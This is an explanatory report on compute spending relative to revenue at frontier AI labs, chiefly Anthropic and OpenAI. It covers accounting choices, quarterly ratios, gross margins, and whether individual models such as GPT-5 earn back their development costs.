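# Compute spending and revenue at frontier AI labs

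## What does the ratio of compute spending to revenue measure?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have the fullest public financial records. The largest expense of both is compute, the use of specialised chips in data centres. The compute-to-revenue ratio is a lab's compute expense in a period divided by its revenue in the same period. At a ratio of 2, the lab spends two dollars on compute for every dollar of revenue, and investors or lenders have to supply the difference. The ratio for a single company and year can differ by a factor of more than three, depending on what the analyst counts as compute and as revenue.

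### What the labs buy

Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It has also agreed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. Its chips include graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Anthropic has written software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip. OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024 and used Microsoft's data centres.

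Cloud companies commonly price this capacity by the chip-hour. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges imply a training cost of about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion.

A lab that rents compute under an ordinary cloud contract doesn't pay to equip the data centre. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the supplier pays for the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, against a compute expense of about $8.9 billion. But flexible rental is more expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute, about half the quarter's total, under short-term commitments.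 *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year terms. A lab's compute expense can therefore rise because it uses more chips or because it pays more for each one.

Labs use compute to run finished models and to develop new ones. Inference compute runs finished models. Each time a user sends ChatGPT a question, chips in a data centre calculate the answer, so the cost grows with use. Development compute covers experiments, data generation and training runs, including runs that fail and runs for models the lab never releases. A lab chooses how much to spend on development, and spends the money before the resulting model has earned anything.

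### Why a ratio below 1 is not yet profit

In this report, the ratio is compute expense divided by recognised revenue, meaning the sales that a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Anthropic gives the inverse, revenue per dollar of compute, in its prospectus, the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Tully calls this inverse "compute efficiency". It was 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which converts to a ratio of 0.48. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expresses the same result as 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. Tully gives two slightly different figures for the last quarter of 2025, 67 cents of revenue per dollar of compute and an efficiency of 0.69, which convert to ratios of 1.49 and 1.45.

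A lab with a ratio below 1 earns more than it spends on compute, but it can still make a loss after other expenses. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute, a ratio of 0.58, which left about $7.1 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, resulting in an operating loss of $567 million. Besides compute, these expenses included $1.7 billion for staff, about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and spending on marketing and administration.

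Net loss, which headlines usually report, is a poor substitute for the ratio. Anthropic's net loss for that quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

### A worked example: OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion. It spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute, and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, which it amortised over "multiple years".

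Amortisation spreads a cost over the years in which a company expects to benefit from it. If a lab spends $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and amortises it over two years, it records a $1 billion expense in each of 2024 and 2025, even though it used all the compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule like this, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate the cost OpenAI incurred during the year, and the same revenue therefore gives three different ratios.

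| Compute counted | Expense | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | $1.8 billion | 0.5 |
| Training, inference and research as amortised | $5.8 billion | 1.6 |
| Training, inference and research as incurred | $6.8 billion | 1.8 |

The inference-only figure helps show whether customers cover the cost of serving them, but it leaves out most of what OpenAI spent on compute. Of the two fuller figures, the one that counts research spending in the year it is incurred is closer to what the lab consumed that year. Amortising research spending makes a fast-growing lab's costs look lower, because each year's accounts include only part of that year's large bill and part of a smaller earlier one.

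The two-year schedule is a guess. On a three-year schedule, $1 billion of amortised cost would imply $3 billion of research compute and a ratio of 2.1. The method also treats the whole $1 billion as a charge for 2024's research. If some of it was for 2023's research, OpenAI's research compute for 2024 cost less than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI could not determine how OpenAI separates "training" from "research", and it groups them as $5 billion of research and development compute. The underlying figures come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection.

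Audited accounts that have since leaked provide a partial check. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published the main figures, which the Financial Times verified. Revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, matching Epoch AI's figure. Research and development cost $7.81 billion, enough to include $5 billion of compute as well as researchers' pay. Cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, was $2.65 billion, well above Epoch AI's $1.8 billion for inference. If inference made up all of that cost, the inference-only ratio would be 0.7, and the ratio including research compute as incurred would be 2.1. The finding that OpenAI spent more on compute than it earned holds with either inference figure.

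### Other choices that move the ratio

Labs often announce annualised revenue, or run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. For a growing company this exceeds what it earned over the past year, so dividing a year's compute expense by it makes the ratio too low. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the lab's recognised revenue for 2025 at $4.585 billion and its annualised revenue at the end of that year at $9 billion. Using the annualised figure roughly halves the ratio. The gap is smaller at OpenAI. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion at a yearly pace, and it told investors that its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

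The two labs also count sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, the cloud company keeps $20, and the lab's compute costs $50. A lab that books the whole $100 has a ratio of 0.50, while a lab that books only its own $80 has a ratio of 0.63. Anthropic books the full amount and lists the partner's cut under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. US accounting rules permit both methods, but Anthropic's produces the lower ratio for the same business. However, OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft can lower OpenAI's ratio. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, and Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's inference bill excludes this. Where Microsoft passes on part of the income from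 those products, OpenAI gains revenue without the matching compute expense.

OpenAI in turn pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, about 20% according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), though neither company has publicly confirmed the rate. Subtracting that share from OpenAI's 2024 revenue would leave about $3 billion and raise the ratio with research as incurred from 1.8 to 2.3. Zitron's figure of $17.2 billion for OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 may combine the revenue share with compute spending, so treating it all as compute could make the ratio too high. The revenue share might also explain the puzzle in the 2024 accounts. 20% of revenue is $0.74 billion, and adding it to Epoch AI's $1.8 billion gives $2.5 billion, close to the audited cost of revenue, which is where standard accounting would put the payment. But Sevilla and colleagues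 also cite a press report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting alone in 2024, which would account for most of that line without the revenue share.

Free users also complicate the ratio. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million subscribe, according to TechSpot. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which around $4.5 billion was for paying users. A lab can book the cost of serving free users as a cost of revenue or, since free access attracts subscribers, as marketing. If it chooses marketing, an analyst who counts only the inference in cost of revenue will underestimate the ratio. Booking it as marketing also raises the reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

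Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI has counted free-user inference as sales and marketing. They found reports that this category rose from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025, and they attributed the jump to free-user inference. The audited figures only partly support them. Sales and marketing came to $1.11 billion in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025, so the $300 million figure evidently left something out. But only $527 million of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft. Unless other suppliers ran much of the free service, most of its cost is probably recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

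News reports about AI infrastructure often give the cost of building a data centre. The owner pays this once and recovers it through several years of rent, so dividing it by a lab's annual revenue makes the ratio far too high. Counting only the lab's own capital spending makes the ratio too low. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's capital spending was $482 million, or 3% of its revenue, while its compute expense was 55% of revenue. The difference between capital spending and compute expense will matter more as Anthropic develops Anthropic Direct, in which partners operate data centres dedicated to the company and Anthropic leases, or sometimes buys, the equipment. When a lab buys chips, it records their cost as depreciation over their useful life.

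The largest reported numbers are compute commitments, which are contracts for capacity in future periods. Anthropic's commitments reached about $895.4 billion in its amended prospectus of November 2026, more than fifty times its revenue for the preceding quarter. Most of that is for capacity it has yet to use. In Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion falls in the twelve months after September 2026 and roughly half the total falls after 2030. Commitments are also hard to compare between articles. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion from the original October prospectus, Tully $630 billion and Parekh about $800 billion, because they added up different sets of contracts. Commitments affect whether a lab can meet its future bills, but they do not belong in a ratio for a past period.

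### How reliable the figures are

A prospectus is the best source, since the company publishes it under securities law and is liable for misstatements. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy. Anthropic also reports "compute and infrastructure" as one expense, which is enough to calculate the ratio but does not separate inference from development. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported the two separately when they listed in January 2026.

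Leaked audited accounts come next. An auditor has examined the numbers, but the public sees only the lines a journalist chose to publish. In OpenAI's case, those lines combine compute with salaries and other costs.

Investor documents that reporters have seen are less dependable, mainly because companies choose their own measures in them, such as OpenAI's adjusted operating margin of -109% for the third quarter of 2026. Adjustments can be large, and Anthropic's margin for the same quarter was 15% with its adjustments and -3% without them. Revenue figures in these documents are more dependable. Anthropic showed investors revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter before it filed the final figure of $16.96 billion.

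Company projections rank lower still, although those made late in a year can be close to the actual figure. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for that year's revenue was $4.5 billion, and actual revenue was $4.585 billion.

Outside estimates depend on all of these and add their own assumptions. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI added a reported $4.1 billion for training to $2.7 billion for inference, which it derived from a reported gross margin of 40%, and got a total of $6.8 billion. It called the result "somewhat speculative". The prospectus later showed that compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and the efficiency figure for the final quarter implies about $3 billion more, or about $7.4 billion for the year. Epoch AI's estimate was about 8% too low, and part of that gap may be infrastructure that it did not set out to count.

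## How much have the labs spent on compute for each dollar of revenue?

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and had $2.545 billion in revenue, so it spent $1.72 on compute for each dollar of revenue. In the same months of 2026, it spent $18.808 billion and had $33.242 billion in revenue, or $0.57 per dollar. OpenAI spent about $1.80 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and probably $1.30 to $1.40 in 2025. Its spending plan for 2026 implies $1.40 to $1.50.

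The table gives revenue and compute expense in billions of dollars. All the ratios are calculated. An asterisk marks a revenue or compute figure that is calculated or estimated.

| Lab | Period | Revenue | Compute expense | Ratio | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | Unknown | 0.43 | Above 1.1 | Outside analysis |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 0.38* | 2.4* | 6–7 | Press report of draft prospectus |
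| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 2.01 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05* | 1.48 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.04* | 2.95* | 1.45 | Prospectus and press report of draft |
| Anthropic | Full year 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 1.60 | Prospectus and press report of draft |
| Anthropic | First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.4* | 0.72 | Prospectus |
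| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | 0.48 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 0.58 | Amended prospectus |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 3.7 | 6.8* | 1.8 | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 13.07 | 17–19* | 1.3–1.4 | Leaked audited accounts and outside estimates |
| OpenAI | Full year 2026 | 32–35* | 50 (planned) | 1.4–1.5 | Investor figures and company plan |

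### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's 2023 compute expense at $433 million. The company's recognised revenue that year is uncertain but was presumably lower than the roughly $380 million of 2024, which would mean it spent more than $1.10 on compute for each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 amount, while its revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters account of its draft prospectus relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). These figures imply that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute in 2024 on revenue of about $0.38 billion, a ratio of 6.4. Because both multiples are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 7. Aigazine's *Anthropic projects lower infrastructure costs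 than OpenAI's* reports a similar figure from the company's own projections, which put server spending at around 600% of revenue in 2024 and roughly 140% in 2025. The actual figure for 2025 was 160%.

The 2024 ratio was so high mainly because Anthropic had little revenue. Its revenue that year was about a tenth of OpenAI's, but its compute expense was more than a third of OpenAI's. A lab has to pay to develop a competitive model before it can sell access to it, and having few customers doesn't make the model cheaper to develop.

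The ratio fell during 2025 as sales grew. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute and earned $1.163 billion in the first half. That is a ratio of 2.01. Subtracting these amounts from the nine-month totals gives a third-quarter ratio of 1.48, and subtracting the nine-month totals from the full year gives 1.45 for the fourth quarter. The fourth-quarter figure works out to 69 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, which supports the efficiency figure of 0.69 that Tully reported for that quarter over the 67 cents in the same article.

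### Why Anthropic's ratio fell below 1 and then rose

The ratio falls whenever revenue grows faster than compute expense, and in early 2026 revenue grew much faster. The growth rates below are quarter-over-quarter, calculated from the quarterly figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue growth | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 132% | 15% |
| Second | 144% | 64% |
| Third | 47% | 78% |

In the first quarter, Anthropic more than doubled its revenue while spending only slightly more on compute. It could have done this by keeping its chips busier, by running more efficient models or by moving chips from development to serving customers. Its accounts don't show how much each contributed.

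Anthropic's pricing also helped. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, and the rest from subscriptions. When a customer on usage-based pricing gives Claude a longer task, Anthropic's inference cost and the customer's bill both rise.

Anthropic's compute expense grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter, raising the ratio from 0.48 to 0.58. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which Anthropic attributes its operating loss "primarily" to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and the donation-matching charges. The donation-matching charges don't affect the ratio because they aren't compute spending.

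Anthropic has said that short-term capacity costs extra, but not how much. If the ratio had stayed at 0.48, third-quarter compute would have cost about $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it did. Higher prices alone would explain the difference if the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity would have cost about $3.3 billion at long-term rates, a premium of roughly 50%. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic also used more compute per dollar of revenue, perhaps for development or to prepare for later demand.

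Anthropic was probably already paying for some short-term capacity in the second quarter. Its compute expense that quarter was $5.6 billion, more than the $4.9 billion for the third quarter without the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity. This assumes that Anthropic didn't cut its long-term spending between the two quarters.

Price cuts had a smaller effect. Anthropic estimates that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that revenue back would lower the ratio to 0.56, so the cuts account for about a fifth of the rise. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes into service, Nolan reports.

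A lab makes an operating profit only if the ratio is far enough below 1 for the remaining revenue to cover its other expenses. In the first quarter, at a ratio of 0.72, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion, calculated from its first-half and second-quarter results. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter at 0.48, and lost $567 million in the third at 0.58. Expenses other than compute took up 45% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic needed a ratio of 0.55 or less to avoid an operating loss. Without the non-cash donation charges, it could have broken even at 0.67, and at its actual ratio it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

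### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, cost of revenue of $7.5 billion and research and development expenses of $19.18 billion, but no separate figure for compute. The research and development total includes $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft.

One estimate of OpenAI's compute spending counts everything it paid Microsoft, its main supplier. That was $17.2 billion, or $1.32 for each dollar of revenue. If the total includes Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, removing that share (about $2.6 billion) lowers the ratio to $1.12. But the estimate leaves out any compute that OpenAI rented elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave alongside Microsoft as companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic.

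Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion, or $1.30 for each dollar of revenue. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and development. Sevilla and colleagues cite a figure of more than $8 billion for inference, and doubling it gives at least $16 billion, or $1.20 for each dollar of revenue. The two estimates are consistent, but they may come from the same company documents.

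The $8 billion for inference and the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development add up to $18.6 billion, or 1.4 times its revenue. This total may count some compute twice. The reported inference bill is larger than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue, so if both figures are right, OpenAI must have recorded part of the bill elsewhere. If it recorded that part under research and development, the total includes it twice.

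In the accounts, cost of revenue and research and development together came to $26.7 billion, about 2.0 times revenue. That total is a rough ceiling on OpenAI's compute expense because it also includes salaries and other costs. The best estimate of compute expense is 1.3 to 1.4 times revenue, and even the lowest of these calculations puts it above revenue.

OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion serving free users in 2025, which added about 0.27 to its ratio and explains part of the difference from Anthropic. The two labs also account differently for sales through cloud partners, which adds to the difference.

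### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating margin was -109% in the third quarter, which implies an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion and spending of roughly $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. That spending includes staff, marketing and other expenses as well as compute, but not the costs that OpenAI excludes from its adjusted figures.

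If OpenAI spends the planned $50 billion on compute in 2026, its ratio for the full year will depend on fourth-quarter revenue. If that revenue matches the third quarter's $10 billion, OpenAI will earn $32.4 billion in 2026 and the ratio will be 1.54. If it is $12.5 billion, in line with the annualised revenue of $50 billion that OpenAI gave investors for the end of September, the ratio will be 1.43. Either ratio would be slightly higher than in 2025, but the estimates for that year are too uncertain to establish a rise.

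Calculating quarterly ratios requires knowing when OpenAI spent the money. Splitting the $50 billion evenly gives a ratio of 2.2 in the first quarter and 1.25 in the third. But OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing quickly, so it probably spent less than $12.5 billion a quarter early in the year and more later. The $50 billion is also a planned figure, and the actual expense could differ.

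### How fast compute spending is growing

Josh You found in November 2026 that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times what it spent in 2023. Its calculated growth was uneven, at 5.6-fold in 2024, threefold in 2025, and 4.8-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

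At these rates, a lab has to triple or quadruple its revenue every year to keep its ratio constant. OpenAI has roughly done so. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Its compute also tripled, so its ratio has changed little since 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier. This growth far outpaced that of its compute, and its ratio fell from 1.48 to 0.58.

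You and Bye caution that some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking a larger rival. They therefore also look at the two labs' combined annualised revenue, which tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Based on the figures in the table, the two labs together spent about $2.30 on compute per dollar of revenue in 2024 and about $1.40 in 2025. If OpenAI had spent three quarters of its planned $50 billion by the end of September 2026, the combined ratio for those nine months would be about 1.0, meaning that revenue would just cover compute and leave nothing for staff or other costs.

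Computing power has grown faster than spending, because newer chips do more computation for the same money and electricity. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s.

### Other labs

Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides the operating expenses of Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai into development compute, other compute and everything else. According to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces the results, compute made up 57% to 70% of spending at the three labs. Z.ai spent 58% of its total on development compute alone in the first half of 2025.

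These percentages are shares of spending, which can stay nearly constant while the ratio of compute to revenue changes a lot. In Anthropic's prospectus figures, compute was 58% of operating expenses in 2025 and 56% in the third quarter of 2026, while the ratio of compute to revenue fell from 1.60 to 0.58. A lab that spends 57% of its budget on compute has a ratio above 1 only if its total expenses are more than 1.75 times its revenue. The Chinese companies are also much smaller. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

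The lab xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of SpaceX, and SpaceX files public accounts. In October 2026 SpaceX announced its first profit as a public company, and Parekh attributes it to the AI business. However, that business also rents data centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Rent from Anthropic is revenue for SpaceX and a compute expense for Anthropic. The ratio of compute spending to revenue for the whole AI business would therefore cover both the lab and the rental business, and it could be low even if Grok earned much less than it cost to develop and run.

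Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta Superintelligence Labs has a usable ratio of compute spending to revenue, because their parent companies divide their chips between AI labs, other products and, at Google, cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's total, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The range for Meta's lab is 0.6 to 1.6 million. An estimate of either lab's compute expense could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

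Gemini's revenue is even harder to determine. Sacra notes that Google can build Gemini into Search, Workspace, Android and Chrome. When Gemini answers a question in Search, Google may earn money from an ad on the same page, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of that income to attribute to the model.

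## Does income from running models pay for developing them?

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost money in 2025. Their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both argue that each model earns back what it cost to develop, but that the company makes a loss because it is already paying for a more expensive successor. If they are right, a lab could become profitable once its development costs stop growing so fast.

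Amodei illustrated the argument with round numbers on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. In his example, quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, then earns $200 million from it in 2024 while training a $1 billion model. The table continues the pattern for two more years, on the assumption that development costs level off in 2026.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of developing the next model | Company's result |
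|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $0.1 billion | -$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | -$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | -$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

Each model in the table earns twice what it cost to develop, yet the company's losses grow until it stops raising its development budget. The table leaves out the cost of inference. At a gross margin of 50%, the first model's $200 million of revenue leaves $100 million, just enough to cover its development cost. At any lower margin, every model in the table loses money.

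### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They published their estimates in January 2026 and revised them in March, when new information led them to raise their estimate of inference costs. OpenAI's revenue and costs are available only for the whole company, so they counted everything it sold in those four months, including older models.

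Revenue from GPT-5 was about $6 billion, and inference compute for paying and free users cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion and a gross margin near 30%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 45%. Sevilla and colleagues based this estimate on a reported gross margin of 33% for all of 2025, not on an independent measurement of GPT-5. They derived the year's inference bill from that margin and assigned GPT-5 a share in proportion to revenue. If GPT-5 was cheaper to run than earlier models, its true margin was higher.

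They then compared the $2 billion with OpenAI's research and development spending in the four months between the April release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, and the launch of GPT-5. That spending was about $5 billion, including researchers' pay and training data as well as compute, so GPT-5 had earned back about 40% of it when OpenAI released the next model.

The $5 billion figure is consistent with OpenAI's audited accounts, but only because two errors roughly cancel. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, while the audited figure is $19.18 billion. They also assigned 35% of the year's spending to the four months before launch, which looks too high. Those months cover 31% of the year, and if spending grew 2.3-fold a year, as they assume, those months would account for just under 29% of it, or about $5.5 billion of the audited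 total.

### How long GPT-5 would have needed

GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover $5 billion at a gross profit of $2 billion every four months. The table shows how the payback time changes with gross margin if revenue stays at $1.5 billion a month.

| Assumption | Gross profit per month | Months to recover $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin of 25% | $0.38 billion | 13 |
| Central estimate | $0.5 billion | 10 |
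| Gross margin of 45% | $0.68 billion | 7 |
| Inference for free users left out | About $1 billion | 5 |

The last row treats free use as a marketing cost, because almost half of OpenAI's inference spending went to serving people who paid nothing. GPT-5 would still have fallen about a month short of paying for its development. OpenAI has to pay for free use however analysts classify it.

Growing revenue would shorten the payback time. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gross profit rose to about $600 million in December 2025 and $700 million in February 2026. If all of that profit had come from GPT-5, the model would have recovered its cost in eight to nine months. But some of the growth probably came from GPT-5.2, which replaced it. Counting the two models as one product adds GPT-5.2's revenue, but also at least two more months of research spending. On that basis, OpenAI had spent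 more than $7 billion and earned back about $4 billion by March, and it might have broken even after three more months.

If GPT-5's revenue also had to cover the company's other running costs, it would never have earned back the model's development cost, however long the model stayed in use. Staff who worked on serving the model, marketing and administration cost about $1.7 billion, which used up nearly all the gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimate the resulting operating margin at -5%, before Microsoft's share of revenue. They consider gross margin a better guide to the long run, since marketing costs usually grow more slowly than sales.

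The result also depends on which research counts toward GPT-5's cost. The $5 billion includes work that will help later models, but leaves out earlier work on o1 and o3 that probably contributed to GPT-5's reasoning abilities. GPT-5's $2 billion of gross profit would have covered its cost only if no more than 40% of the $5 billion was attributed to it. There is no standard way to divide research costs between models. A lab that excludes failed experiments and shared research from every model's cost can report that all its models are profitable and still be unable to pay for its research.

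### Why development takes so much compute

The final training run, which produces the model customers use, accounts for a small part of development compute. Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Lab | Period | Development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
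| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments and other development work. A frontier lab has many plausible ideas and can find out which work at scale only by trying them.

For the Chinese labs, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it required:

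Cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. For example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations at 25% utilisation, on chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, takes about 3.3 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.7 million.

The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Final runs also probably make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

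If the cost of a model means only its final training run, Altman and Amodei's claim is easily true for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on development compute in 2025, which implies about $2.4 billion in the four months before GPT-5's launch. If final runs took 10% of that, as in 2024, they cost about $240 million, and GPT-5 earned more than eight times as much in gross profit. But OpenAI also had to pay for the experiments it needed to choose the right final run.

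Rivals can avoid some of that expense by copying what works. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If copying lets rivals run fewer experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their development compute. MiniMax's higher share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

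### The trend in gross margins

A higher gross margin lets a lab recover development costs sooner. The reported figures for OpenAI disagree about what happened between 2024 and 2025.

| Lab | Period | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 40% | Press report of inference and hosting costs |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 28% | Calculated from audited accounts |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 33% | Press report |
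| OpenAI | 2025 | 43% | Calculated from audited accounts |
| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | 39% | Press report of shareholder documents |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 40% | Company projection |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | At least 52% | Calculated from total compute expense |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | At least 42% | Calculated from total compute expense |

Press reports show OpenAI's margin falling between 2024 and 2025, while the audited accounts show it rising. The difference probably comes from where OpenAI records Microsoft's revenue share and the cost of inference for free users. The most recent change is clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that the margin rose from 33% to 39%, and 33% matches the figure reported for 2025.

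Anthropic's margins for 2026 are approximate minimums, because they subtract all its compute spending from revenue, including spending on development. Sacra cautions that this calculation does not establish a gross margin. The gross margin must be higher unless other costs of serving customers, such as support staff, are large. Palazzolo gives a much higher figure, 85%, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that were the gross margin for the second quarter, inference would have cost about $1.7 billion and about 70% of Anthropic's compute expense would have gone to development. The 85% figure may leave out some inference costs, such as those of serving free users.

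### Moving compute from development to serving

Labs can use many of the same chips for development and inference. A lab that needed a profit could therefore run fewer experiments and sell the freed capacity to customers. Its compute bill would stay the same while its revenue rose. On this argument, labs choose to lose money because they are buying development compute to prepare for a much larger business next year.

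Anthropic could have eliminated its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 by shifting at most about $330 million of compute, or 3% of the quarter's total, to serving customers, if customers were waiting to buy. It earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute that quarter, and more than that per dollar of inference, since only part of the compute served customers.

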